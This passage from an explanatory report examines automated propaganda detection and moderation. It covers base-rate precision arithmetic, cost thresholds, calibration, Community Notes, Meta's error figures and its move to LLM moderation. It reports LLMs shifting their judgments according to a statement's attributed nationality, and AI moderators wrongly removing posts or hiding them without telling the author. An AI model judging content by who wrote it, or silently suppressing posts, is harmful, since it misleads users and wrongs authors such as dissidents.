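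Outlet-derived labels can also influence systems that appear not to use them. The system in *Interpretable Propaganda Detection in News Articles* (2021) predicts whether individual sentences contain propaganda, but one of its inputs is Proppy's score for the whole article. The system can therefore rate a neutral sentence as more likely to be propaganda because the article around it resembles articles from a listed website.

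### Scoring outlets by their techniques

The software that Da San Martino, Shaar and colleagues (2020) describe in *Prta* learned from hand-marked spans instead of outlet-derived labels. Prta was a public website that highlighted 18 persuasion techniques in news articles and compared outlets by how much they used them. It is now a historical example, since it predates the use of prompted general models for this task. Its score for an article was a simple proportion:

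score = words inside at least one flagged span ÷ all words in the article

The persuasive sentence about school lunches has 24 words, 14 of them in marked spans, so by itself it would score 58%. A 600-word article that contained it and had nothing else flagged would score 2.3%. The score doesn't depend on who is speaking, so it would be the same whether the reporter wrote the sentence or quoted it from an angry parent.

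This matters for one of Prta's more surprising findings. In coverage of gun control, the software flagged a lot of loaded language from both the BBC and Fox News, along with heavy use of labelling and doubt by the BBC and a preference for flag-waving and slogans at Fox News. The labelling and doubt could have been the BBC's own, the words of politicians it quoted, or mistakes by the software. The researchers do not report how many of the flags were right. In tests, the software had an F1 of 0.61 for deciding whether a sentence contained any technique and only 0.23 for marking the words and naming the technique.

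Even if Prta had correctly identified propaganda techniques in the BBC's articles, that would not have made the BBC a propagandist. Prta also found heavy use of flag-waving and appeals to fear in a May 1940 speech by Winston Churchill. The researchers considered this understandable because he was preparing the British population for war.

### Does the author's name change the verdict?

A general language model doesn't need labels derived from outlets, but its training data includes a great deal of text about outlets and countries. If a platform includes the byline in the prompt, the model's rating might reflect the author as well as the article.

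Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral. The models first wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 contentious topics. Each model then rated how much it agreed with every statement under ten conditions. The prompt named no author in one condition and attributed the statement to a person, someone from a particular country or a language model in the others. Because the text stayed the same, any consistent change in the ratings had to come from the attribution.

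With no author named, average agreement was mostly above 90%. It fell in all four models when the prompt attributed the same statements to "a person from China". The largest overall drop, 6.2 percentage points, was in Deepseek Reasoner, which is itself Chinese. On international relations the differences were larger:

| Model | Drop in agreement, "a person from China" against no named author |
|---|---|
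| Deepseek Reasoner | 24.4 points |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 points |
| Mistral | 4.5 points (not statistically significant) |
| o3-mini | 2.6 points |

One case suggests how this can happen. Deepseek Reasoner gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence an agreement score of 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its reasoning for the 0% score was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. It was assessing whether the opinion fit the author's nationality, which has nothing to do with whether the argument was good. Chinese dissidents would be especially exposed to this mistake.

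The bias varied. Deepseek Reasoner and Mistral agreed slightly more with statements about the war in Gaza when they were attributed to Chinese people, and slightly less when they were attributed to Americans.

Agreeing with a statement is also different from labelling it propaganda, and models wrote all the statements, so the size of these effects may not carry over to news. *Media Source Matters More Than Content* (Dai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides related evidence about outlets, but it covers political bias in the sources that language models cite, and choosing a source to cite is different from accusing it of propaganda. A direct test would show a model the same article under the names of the BBC, a Russian state broadcaster and an unknown blog, and ask each time which techniques it contained. Until a platform has run such a test on its own system, it would be safer to remove the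 byline and the outlet's name from the prompt when the question is only about wording.

It sometimes makes sense to consider the source, as when someone is investigating a covert campaign. But a flag for "loaded language" appears to describe the words, so the writer can't know if a nationality or an outlet's name affected it.

### Honest news written with AI

Detectors may also learn to treat signs of AI writing as signs of propaganda. Faye and colleagues raised this possibility about their own corpus in 2026, because some of its propaganda articles may have been partly AI-written. They cited *Fake news detectors are biased against texts generated by large language models*, a 2023 paper by Su and colleagues.

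Icard and colleagues' study shows how easily such a bias could arise. They collected 2,646 French articles from 84 websites linked to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation, and compared them with 2,385 human-written articles from the mainstream press. They found traces of the instructions given to a language model on 50 of the 84 websites. One published article still contained the model's checklist of ten editorial instructions, which included condemning the French president, speaking positively of Putin and not mentioning other media.

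The propaganda was vaguer and more subjective, and a smaller share of its sentences contained quotations (an average of 11%, against 32% in the mainstream articles). Some of these differences match the instructions, so they probably reflect what the propagandists wanted. Others could come from the way language models write. Icard and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these two causes, because all the propaganda in their comparison was presumably AI-generated and all the ordinary news was human-written.

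A detector trained on those two groups could score very well by recognising AI prose. It might then flag a local newspaper that used a language model to tidy up an accurate report of a council meeting, and miss propaganda written by a person. To check for this, researchers would need to test the detector on human-written propaganda, on honest articles produced with AI, and on honest articles before and after AI editing.

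## Calculation: what the test scores imply on a platform

A moderator can't work out from test scores alone how likely a flag is to be right, because precision also depends on prevalence, the share of sentences that contain a technique. That share was half in Sharma and colleagues' test, and it may be very different in an ordinary news feed.

### From error rates to precision

Call recall r, the false positive rate f and prevalence p. Propaganda makes up a share p of all articles, and the detector flags a fraction r of it, which gives rp. Innocent articles make up the remaining 1 − p, and the detector flags a fraction f of those, which gives f(1 − p). Precision is the first amount divided by the sum of the two:

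precision = rp ÷ (rp + f(1 − p))

Suppose a detector for whole articles had the rates that GPT-4.1 showed on single sentences in the test by Sharma and colleagues, with r = 0.91 and f = 0.42. Out of 10,000 articles, it would flag these:

| Prevalence | Propaganda flagged | Innocent articles flagged | Precision | f needed for 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,550 | 2,100 | 68% | 10% |
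| 10% | 910 | 3,780 | 19% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 455 | 3,990 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 91 | 4,158 | 2% | 0.1% |

The detector is equally good in every row. To reach 90% precision at 1% prevalence, it could flag no more than about one innocent article in 980.

A flag multiplies the odds that an item is propaganda by r ÷ f, which here is about 2.2. At 1% prevalence, it raises those odds from 1:99 to only about 1:46. Precision of 90% means odds of 9:1, so a flag would have to multiply the starting odds by 891. Better recall would hardly help, because even if the detector caught every piece of propaganda, its precision would still be only 2.3%.

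Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, reached the same conclusion about software that detects computer intrusions. He imagined a site that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector caught all 20 and flagged only one innocent record in 100,000, about a third of its alarms would still be false.

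Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, checked the formula against financial data. Their software scanned share-index futures for price jumps around official announcements, and the official release dates showed which detections were real. On two sets of dates, with prevalences of 100% and 82%, its precision was 100% and 91%. On another set, with a prevalence of 10.5%, its precision was 18.3%. The formula gave 17.7% for that set, a much closer estimate than the average of about 95% from the first two.

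Published precision in propaganda detection depends just as much on how common propaganda is in the test data. GPT-5.4 reached 73% precision in Tonneau and colleagues' test of Russian narratives. With the same error rates and a prevalence of 1%, its precision would fall to about 12%.

Accuracy is an even worse guide when propaganda is rare. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report indicators of the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, show that a high accuracy score can hide many errors. They built a filter from ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million reader comments, of which 5.9% were toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate, but a filter that removed nothing would have been 94% accurate. The keyword filter missed two-thirds of the toxic comments,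 and 42% of its removals were wrong.

### How far the 42% can be trusted

The 42% comes from only 100 sentences, but precision would be low even if the true rate were somewhat different. At 10% prevalence, precision would be 23% if the true rate were 33%, and 16% if it were 52%.

A much bigger source of uncertainty is that the sentences came mostly from propagandist websites. The false positive rate for mainstream news is therefore unknown and could be far lower. If it were 5%, with recall unchanged, precision would be 67% at 10% prevalence and 16% at 1% prevalence. A model may also behave differently when it judges a whole article instead of one sentence.

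A detector's f varies with the articles it checks. In *When Agents Persuade*, the classifier for whole documents wrongly flagged none of the non-propaganda articles written by GPT-4o, 14.4% of those by Llama 3.1 and 24.5% of those by Mistral 3. The Llama articles it wrongly flagged contained an average of 2.6 persuasion techniques, compared with 2.2 in those it cleared. Huang and colleagues could apply their false positive rate from one set of dates to another, but a platform can't assume that this will work for news. It would have to measure f on the articles its own users post.

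Measuring prevalence is laborious too. People would have to read about 9,500 randomly chosen articles to estimate a prevalence of 1% to within a fifth of its value, with 95% confidence. Wei and colleagues found they could cut such work by up to half by first sorting the material with a classifier and then sampling from each group.

### What counts as a hit

The right value of p depends heavily on what the platform is looking for. Persuasion techniques are very common. *Lumen* (2021), a study of influence cues in news, phishing emails and political adverts, found at least one principle of persuasion in 96% of the texts, and appeals to authority in 88% of the mainstream news texts from the political centre.

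If 96% of articles contain a technique, a flag from the imagined detector would be right 98% of the time. That is only two percentage points better than flagging every article, which would be right 96% of the time.

Covert campaigns are probably rare, but we have no good measure of their prevalence. *False memories to fake news* (2026), a review of misinformation research, cites work arguing that fake-news sources supply a minuscule share of the information people consume. That share doesn't measure covert campaigns directly, because they can also use ordinary-looking outlets and accounts, but it gives no support to a prevalence anywhere near 50%.

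The 98% for techniques does not carry over to campaigns. If a technique detector flagged 95% of the articles in covert campaigns and 90% of all other articles, a flag would raise the probability that an article belonged to a campaign from 1% to about 1.1%. Even a detector that found techniques almost perfectly could provide almost no evidence about who was behind an article.

Counting the propaganda techniques in an article may work somewhat better than merely noting that one is present. Faye and colleagues found that articles from propaganda sites used more techniques on average than mainstream articles, particularly loaded language, repetition, exaggeration and appeals to prejudice. But they counted the techniques with software, so the difference partly reflects the software's errors.

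### How sentence errors add up

Many detectors judge sentences, and a platform might flag an article as soon as one of its sentences is flagged. Even a low error rate per sentence can then cause many false flags on articles. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of sentences without propaganda, and its errors are independent, a 40-sentence article without propaganda has a 0.99^40, or 67%, chance of getting no flag. The other 33% of such articles get at least one false flag. Forty sentences is a realistic length, since articles in the corpus of Da San Martino and colleagues averaged 47 sentences, and those from outlets not rated propagandistic averaged 34.

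For no more than 1% of clean articles of that length to be wrongly flagged, the detector could err on only about one innocent sentence in 4,000. At GPT-4.1's error rate of 42%, practically every clean article would be flagged.

Independence is only an approximation because errors cluster. A model that treats "Freedom" in a website's name as loaded language will probably do so whenever the name appears, and a court report that quotes an abusive defendant may draw five false flags in a row. The average stays at 0.4 false flags per clean article, but clustering concentrates them in fewer articles. In the extreme case, the detector would flag every sentence in 1% of clean articles and none in the rest. If no article had more than one error, 40% of clean articles would get a flag. The true share of clean articles flagged must lie between 1% and 40%.

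A platform could reduce false accusations by flagging only articles with at least three flagged sentences. If errors were independent, this rule would wrongly flag only 0.75% of clean articles. Clustered errors make the rule less effective, and it would still wrongly flag the court report with its five quotations. It would also repeatedly flag the same kinds of writer, while most others would never be affected.

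### The cost rule

The standard way to decide how sure a platform should be before it acts is to choose the decision with the lower expected cost, as Elkan (2001) explains in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Let q be the probability that a particular article is propaganda, C_fp the cost of a false accusation and C_fn the cost of a miss, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing.

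- Flagging the article has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_fp.
- Leaving it alone has an expected cost of q × C_fn.

Flagging is cheaper when (1 − q) × C_fp is less than q × C_fn, which rearranges to:

q > C_fp ÷ (C_fp + C_fn)

If a false accusation is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold for flagging is 9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 0.9. For an article that is 80% likely to be propaganda, the expected harm is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 if the platform flags it and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 if it doesn't. The platform should therefore leave the article alone, even though it is probably propaganda. Elkan gives the opposite case, in which a bank can sensibly refuse a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

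With these weights, the imagined detector would do more harm than good even if half of all articles were propaganda. Per 10,000 articles, its 2,100 false accusations and 450 misses would add up to 19,350 units of harm, compared with 5,000 from doing nothing.

The threshold depends only on how harmful a false accusation is relative to missed propaganda, so a platform can set it without putting a monetary value on a reputation. Someone still has to choose that ratio, and the columnist and the platform's lawyers may choose very differently. The ratio can also vary between articles. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) points out that each item can have its own threshold, so a platform could reasonably demand more certainty before acting against a candidate's article just before an election.

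### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

The cost rule works only if the detector's score, q, is calibrated, so that about 90% of the articles it scores at 0.9, for example, really are propaganda. Suppose the true figure is 60%. If a false flag is weighted nine times as heavily as a miss, flagging one of these articles has an expected cost of 0.4 × 9 = 3.6, compared with 0.6 for leaving it alone. A platform that follows the rule will then choose the option with the higher expected cost for every article with that score.

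Language models often fail this test. Researchers usually measure calibration error by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) examined models that screen chatbot prompts and replies, and found that even the best of them had average errors of 14.4 percentage points on prompts and 11.4 on replies. Several models gave most of their answers with over 90% confidence.

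Persuasive writing may make the problem worse. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, asked three small models whether news articles were real or fake, before and after another model reworded the articles. Sensational or emotional rewording raised calibration error by 22 to 40 percentage points, compared with at most 10 for neutral rewording. In a harsher test, fake stories imitated respected newspapers and real ones imitated tabloids. One model's accuracy fell from 87% to 37% on the most damaging set, while its confidence stayed at around 95%.

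These models are much weaker than current ones, they judged truth rather than propaganda, and a single model did all the rewording. Still, a platform that checks calibration on sober news reports should not assume that its scores are equally well calibrated for angry but honest editorials.

Even perfect calibration lasts only as long as prevalence stays the same. Elkan shows how to correct for a change, provided that propaganda and innocent articles each look the same as before:

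new odds = old odds × (odds at the new prevalence ÷ odds at the old prevalence)

If a detector is calibrated on a balanced test, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9:1 that the article is propaganda. On a platform where 1% of articles are propaganda, those odds fall to 9:99, a probability of about 8%. The score would have to be about 0.999 for the probability to reach 90%.

Engineers can also recalibrate a model on labelled examples, but the new scores may be too similar to act on. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, recalibrated models that rated texts for qualities such as politeness. Some methods cut calibration error from above 40 percentage points to below 3, but they often did so by pushing nearly all the confidence scores towards the average, which made them useless for telling one text from another. If a propaganda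 detector's scores all ended up near a prevalence of 10%, none would reach a threshold of 0.9.

### Ranking articles for human review

Automation looks much better when the software only decides which articles reviewers read first. Suppose 100 of a day's 10,000 articles are propaganda and reviewers have time to read about 180. If they chose articles at random, they would find about two of the 100.

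Wei and colleagues' keyword filter had a recall of 33%, and its other figures imply a false positive rate of about 1.5%. A propaganda detector with those rates would flag 33 pieces of propaganda and about 149 innocent articles for review. Its precision of 18% would be far too low for automatic removal, but the flagged articles would make a very good list for reviewers to read. These rates are only an illustration, because toxic comments are probably easier to find by keyword than propaganda is.

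By contrast, the detector with GPT-4.1's rates would produce 4,249 flags. At five minutes each, the reviewers would need 354 hours to read them all, and if they read 180 at random, they would find about four pieces of propaganda. At that error rate, the reviewers need scores that rank the most likely cases first, not just yes-or-no flags.

Ranking can also tolerate poor calibration, because only the order matters. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's ratings matched the human ordering of texts better than any other model's, although its stated confidence was badly wrong. Reviewers who read only the top of the list won't find out what they are missing, so they should also read a random sample of the rest.

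### Stricter thresholds for harsher actions

A platform can apply the cost rule separately to each action. The cost ratios below are invented. The last column shows how common propaganda must be for a flag at GPT-4.1's rates to justify the action.

| Action | False accusation : miss | Threshold | Prevalence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send to a reviewer | 1 : 9 | 10% | 5% |
| Demote | 4 : 1 | 80% | 65% |
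| Label | 9 : 1 | 90% | 81% |
| Remove | 99 : 1 | 99% | 98% |

Even this weak detector could justify human review where a fairly small share of articles were propaganda, but automatic penalties would make sense only where most were.

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) objects that traditional cost-sensitive methods force a decision on every item, however uncertain. Allowing referral to a human reviewer creates two thresholds instead of one. Suppose a false accusation carries a penalty of 9, a miss 1 and a review 0.3, and the reviewer is always right. Leaving the article alone then has the lowest expected penalty when q is below 30%, and automatic flagging does only when q is above about 97%. Articles between those thresholds should go to the reviewer.

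### Two-stage checks

A platform could also require two models to agree before it flags an item. If the second model had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, precision at 1% prevalence would rise from 2% to 4.5%. Reaching 90% precision would require agreement among nine such models, which together would miss 57% of the propaganda.

Real models share many of their mistakes, so the gain would be smaller, and there may be none if the models confer. After conferring, GPT-4.1 had a false positive rate of 53%, which would lower precision at 10% prevalence from 19% to 17%.

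A human check should do better. Assume that a reviewer upholds 90% of the correct flags and only 5% of the wrong ones, which is generous given how often trained readers disagree. Out of 10,000 articles:

| First stage | Prevalence | Articles to read | Rightly upheld | Wrongly upheld | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1's rates | 10% | 4,690 | 819 | 189 | 81% |
| GPT-4.1's rates | 1% | 4,249 | 82 | 208 | 28% |
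| Keyword filter's rates | 10% | 465 | 297 | 7 | 98% |
| Keyword filter's rates | 1% | 182 | 30 | 7 | 80% |

Human review therefore can't make up for a first stage that flags nearly half of all articles that aren't propaganda. If 1% of articles are propaganda, most accusations would still be false after a careful reviewer had approved them. With the stricter first stage, four in five accusations would be correct, but 70% of the propaganda would be missed.

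The table also assumes that reviewers stay equally careful whatever the software sends them. But Axelsson thought that a security officer who kept seeing false alarms would soon learn to ignore them all, even with enough time to investigate each one. Moderators could instead start approving flags out of habit. If they upheld 20% of the wrong flags instead of 5%, precision in the last row would fall from 80% to 50%.

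## Platform records: how automated moderation performs in use

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes estimates of how often it removes posts by mistake. Unlike benchmark scores, these estimates come from decisions about real users' posts. But they do not measure how well software recognises propaganda, because Meta's rules do not forbid persuasion techniques as such.

### What the rules forbid

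Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) groups the company's rules under violence and crime, safety, objectionable content, and integrity and authenticity. Few of these rules concern news. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation, says in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* that Meta removes misinformation only if it is likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or interfere with political processes.

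Applied to the invented story about school lunches, Meta's approach would look roughly like this:

| Version of the story | What Meta may do |
|---|---|
| An article gives the wrong number of pupils | Leave it up, perhaps with a note or a fact-checker's label |
| An article omits the charity's offer | The same |
| An article calls the councillors heartless | Nothing, unless the insult breaks a separate rule, such as the one on harassment |
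| Forty fake parents share an article | Remove the accounts, however accurate the article is |

Platforms can also restrict content based on who publishes it. In September 2024 Meta banned RT and other Russian state media outlets from its apps, citing foreign interference. The ban covered everything they posted, including any factual reporting.

### Fact-checkers and Community Notes

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. Under that programme, outside organisations checked whether claims were true, and Meta could then label the posts. In its replacement, Community Notes, users write short notes that add context to posts, and rate each other's notes. Meta publishes a note only if enough people who usually disagree find it helpful.

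Elsewhere, Meta kept its fact-checkers. The Oversight Board cites press reports that the company renewed their contracts for 2026 with less funding.

X has used a similar system for longer and has published its method. In simplified form, the software tries to explain every rating like this:

predicted rating = average rating + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's slant)

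It estimates all these quantities from the ratings. Suppose "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, the average rating is 0.5, and the raters fall into two equal camps at positions +1 and −1. If everyone in one camp rates a note helpful and nobody in the other does, slant accounts for the whole difference and the note's helpfulness is 0. A note that 80% of each camp rates helpful has a slant of 0 and a helpfulness of 0.3, and only this second note could appear.

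This design guards against the partisanship that Da San Martino and colleagues found among ordinary annotators. Notes can also supply missing facts, which technique detectors cannot. For example, a reader who knew about the charity's offer could mention it in a note on the calm article about school lunches, without accusing the writer of anything.

But the formula places everyone on a single scale, which the Board warns can misrepresent countries where people are divided by religion, language and caste as well as politics. Two groups that usually disagree might both approve a misleading note about a minority, and the software would count their agreement as a sign of quality. The Board advises Meta not to introduce notes in countries in crisis or protracted conflict, and to initially exclude countries with a history of large disinformation networks, whose operators could rate notes in bulk.

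Some evidence suggests that the notes are accurate. In a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Matthew Allen and colleagues judged about 97% of a sample of X's notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be entirely accurate. That figure is closer to precision than to recall, since it doesn't cover misleading posts that never received a note. Several groups told the Oversight Board that such systems publish only a small fraction of proposed notes, often after long delays. They also said that notes tend to appear on low-stakes posts, and that X is far less likely to publish notes in languages other than English.

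In July 2025 X began a pilot in which AI systems could write notes. People still rated them, and an AI-written note had to pass the same test as any other. AI can draft notes much faster than volunteers can check them, so the pilot could relieve a shortage of writers while leaving a shortage of raters in place or even making it worse.

The Board did not assess how effective Meta's own notes had been in the United States, because Meta did not provide the detailed data that an evaluation would need. Meta gave the Board only some figures in confidence, including the number of notes published and the average time to reach consensus. The Board expressed serious doubts that notes could deal with harmful misinformation, given the delays and the small number published.

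### Accurate stories that mislead

Fact-checkers mostly look for false claims, but accurate stories can do more damage than false ones if many more people see them. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand measured this for COVID-19 vaccines in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (*Science*, 2024).

They could not observe how each story on Facebook changed its readers' minds, so they estimated the effect in stages:

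1. In experiments with 18,725 people in total, they showed participants vaccine-related stories and measured how the stories changed their intention to get vaccinated.
2. They used ratings from crowd workers and a machine-learning model to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links that people had shared on Facebook in early 2021.
3. They combined each predicted effect with the number of times US users had seen the link.

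Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more harm per view but accounted for only about 0.3% of views of vaccine-related links. Unflagged stories that encouraged doubts about vaccines reached far more people, and the researchers estimated that their total effect on vaccination intentions was 46 times as large.

Many of the influential stories came from mainstream outlets. One *Chicago Tribune* article reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after being vaccinated and that the authorities were investigating. It received more than six times as many views as all the flagged stories combined. Its facts were accurate, but a reader could easily conclude that the vaccine was dangerous.

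The figure of 46 depends on several assumptions. The researchers measured what people said they intended to do, not whether they got vaccinated, and they predicted most of the effects for stories that no participant had read. Facebook also reduced the spread of stories that fact-checkers flagged, which may explain some of the difference in views. False stories may therefore have done more harm without flagging.

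Still, the gap is so large that the main finding would hold if the estimate were several times too high. A platform that removed every flagged falsehood would have left most of the estimated effect untouched. To reduce the rest, it would have had to act against accurate reporting, which the *Tribune* could reasonably have called censorship. A Community Note could have provided a milder response by adding the number of people vaccinated safely.

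### Meta's accuracy figures

Meta first published the precision of its removals in December 2025, in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), and updated the figures in its enforcement report for the first half of 2026.

| Period | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | More than 90% | More than 87% |
| End of the first half of 2026 | About 91% | About 92% |

About one in eleven removals on Facebook was a mistake in 2026. Meta also says that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025. The two figures are compatible because Meta removes less than 1% of posts. Meta reports hundreds of billions of posts a quarter, so wrongly removing 0.1% of them would mean more than 100 million mistakes.

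Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers sample the posts Meta has acted against and label each one as breaking the rules or not. Two people may label the same post, with a third settling any disagreement. These samples are a much better basis for an error rate than complaints, because they include posts whose authors never complained.

However, Meta chooses the labellers, and they apply Meta's rules. If a rule is too broad, a removal can count as correct even though most readers would think it unfair. The measure covers most enforcement actions but leaves out the violations that Meta missed, so it cannot show whether precision rose because the software improved or because Meta began removing only the clearest cases.

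The average could also hide serious problems with news. Suppose 1% of Facebook's removals were political articles and half of those removals were wrong. Overall precision would still be 91% if 91.4% of the other removals were correct. Meta's enforcement report gives the overall averages for Facebook and Instagram, and these averages would barely change if its systems started treating angry editorials as incitement.

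Averages over time have the same weakness. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a bug that more than doubled the number of false positives for a "very brief period" in the last quarter of 2025. A few days of extra false positives may barely change a quarterly average, but they could matter a lot to a candidate if they fell just before an election.

### The dispute over Meta's newer systems

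In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. It reported promising results from early tests:

- The systems caught 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had found.
- They found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.
- They helped to cut user reports of the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%.

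None of these tests involved news or political argument. A scam has features that software can check, such as a fake web address. People also largely agree on what counts as a scam, while even trained readers often disagree about what counts as propaganda.

Meta moved quickly from human reviewers to large language models. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, cites a *Financial Times* report that the models had replaced people for about half of review requests by June 2026. Meta was aiming for at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* summarises the same newspaper's reporting but says the models reached half of requests in 2025.

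Meta has since told newspapers that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. Those statements do not include the number of mistakes people made in the tests, so the size of the improvement is unclear. If human reviewers had the same precision as Facebook's overall enforcement, 1,000 of their removals would include 910 correct removals and 90 mistakes. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, the AI would make about 1,001 correct removals and 78 mistakes, a precision of 92.8% compared with 91% for people.

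The 13% reduction in mistakes that Meta reports would be an improvement, but the AI could still make many more mistakes on political posts than human reviewers do. Suppose 5% of the human reviewers' mistakes concerned political posts, and the AI made twice as many mistakes on those but 19% fewer on everything else. Its total would be 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.81, or about 87% of the human total, which matches Meta's figure.

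Meta employees gave a very different account in interviews published by the *Guardian* on 25 November 2026 and summarised in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). They said the AI systems handled nuance poorly, particularly in languages other than English, and often removed posts that broke no rule. They also said that some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half their former size, and that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. An insider quoted by the *Financial Times* said the models still removed harmless posts or hid them without telling the author.

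These accounts show kinds of mistake that an average would hide, but they cannot provide an error rate because staff mostly hear about the cases that go wrong. Some staff may also fear for their jobs, while Meta has an interest in defending the change, which the *Financial Times* expected to save it billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost was the reason.

Both sides could be right, because the AI could make fewer mistakes on average but more in some languages, such as Arabic or Swahili. Meta says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, but a system that can process a language may still misjudge sarcasm in it. If AI made decisions faster than people did, the number of mistakes could also rise even as the error rate fell, and a smaller staff would have less time to correct them.

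The systems are also changing. According to The Decoder, Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation but recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. An error rate measured on one model may not apply to its replacement. The models also learn from past decisions by human reviewers. If those reviewers were too quick to remove heated political posts, a model trained on their decisions could learn to do the same, and checking the model against their standard would not reveal the problem.

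The best way to settle the dispute would be to have people and AI judge the same random sample of political posts in several languages. Outside readers could then check the decisions without knowing whether a person or an AI had made each one. In October 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, reported that platforms had disclosed little about how their automated and crowdsourced systems work or are tested. Wallace quotes its conclusion that relying mainly on these systems during a fast-moving election is "an untested proposition".

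### What appeals can show

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, has adjusted its position as automated moderation has spread. In April 2020, when platforms were turning to software during the pandemic, it argued that automated moderation should be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. By July 2026 it had dropped the hope that automation would be temporary. York and McSherry (2026) accept in the title of *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* that the technology will remain, and in the second part they call for accountability to keep pace with it.

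Appeals are an important way to hold platforms accountable. The EU's Digital Services Act lets users challenge a moderation decision within the platform and then take the dispute to an independent body. The number of successful appeals depends heavily on who appeals, so it is an unreliable measure of accuracy.

Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 900 of them wrongly, which matches Facebook's 91% precision. Suppose also that every appeal is decided correctly.

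| Wrongly removed posts appealed | Rightly removed posts appealed | Total appeals | Share of appeals that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2% | 542 | 66% |
| 10% | 10% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 10% | 20% | 1,910 | 5% |

The error rate is 9% in every row. The share of successful appeals matches that rate only when users whose posts were wrongly removed are as likely to appeal as those whose posts were rightly removed. In the first row, most people who broke the rules know it and don't appeal. In the last row, spammers appeal every removal because they lose nothing by it, while many honest users give up.

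In general, if e is the share of removals that are wrong, a the share of those that users appeal, and b the share of correct removals that users appeal:

share of appeals that succeed = ea ÷ (ea + (1 − e)b)

An outsider who knows only the success rate cannot work out e, because a and b are unknown. If the platform also published the total number of removals, the successful appeals would give a minimum number of mistakes, provided the appeals were decided correctly. In the first row, that minimum would be 360, below the true 900.

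Cases before outside bodies are even less typical, because the user must know that the option exists and think the post worth the trouble, and will often have already lost an appeal to the platform. A high reversal rate among these cases would show that outside review is useful to those who reach it, but not that the platform gets most of its decisions wrong. If a body finds for the user because the platform never sent it the post, the result is even weaker evidence about the original decision.

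Appeals also miss most wrongful demotions, because authors seldom notice that their posts have been demoted. To estimate the number of wrongful demotions, a platform has to check a random sample of its own decisions, including decisions to leave posts alone.

### Looking for the network instead of the words

The main alternative to judging an article's prose is to investigate who is spreading it. Meta calls it "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" when networks of accounts work together while hiding who is behind them.

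The operations that Meta described in its report of March 2026 show how varied the signs can be:

- An Iranian network had "creator" accounts, including fake political scientists, and a second set of accounts to amplify them. Meta disrupted it before it had built a real audience.
- A Russian network aimed at sub-Saharan Africa posted AI-generated material as if it were grassroots news.
- A Chinese network targeting Taiwan invited people to submit their complaints about domestic affairs.
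- A Pakistani network used AI to choose targets, write in several languages and make realistic videos.

A technique detector would have had trouble with some of these, because a genuine complaint from a resident of Taiwan might contain no falsehood or unusual rhetoric. The deception was about who was collecting the complaints and why.

This route can also lead to false accusations, because people can take part in a covert campaign without knowing it. Removing their accounts then punishes them for having been deceived. In its report for the third quarter of 2025, Meta described Russian operators who used freelance social media managers in Africa without telling them who they were working for. At the same time, it revised its rules so that genuine groups and pages that such operations had targeted or taken over could stay on its platforms.

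In its report under the EU's disinformation code, Meta (2026) says it acted against 692 million fake accounts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. These totals do not show how much propaganda Meta catches, because people create fake accounts for many purposes, including scams and spam.

Investigators outside the platforms have less evidence, but they can sometimes find signs of origin in the articles themselves. Icard and colleagues found such signs on the French websites of Storm-1516, the pro-Russian operation. The sites posed as news outlets, and some copied the identity of real newspapers such as *Le Monde*.

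Icard and colleagues first had a language model search the 2,646 articles for traces of instructions to an AI. It found them in 238 articles, or 9%:

| Trace | Articles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the task | 115 | A note that the original article did not mention Macron |
| An assumed identity | 81 | A claim to be an expert with over 30 years of experience |
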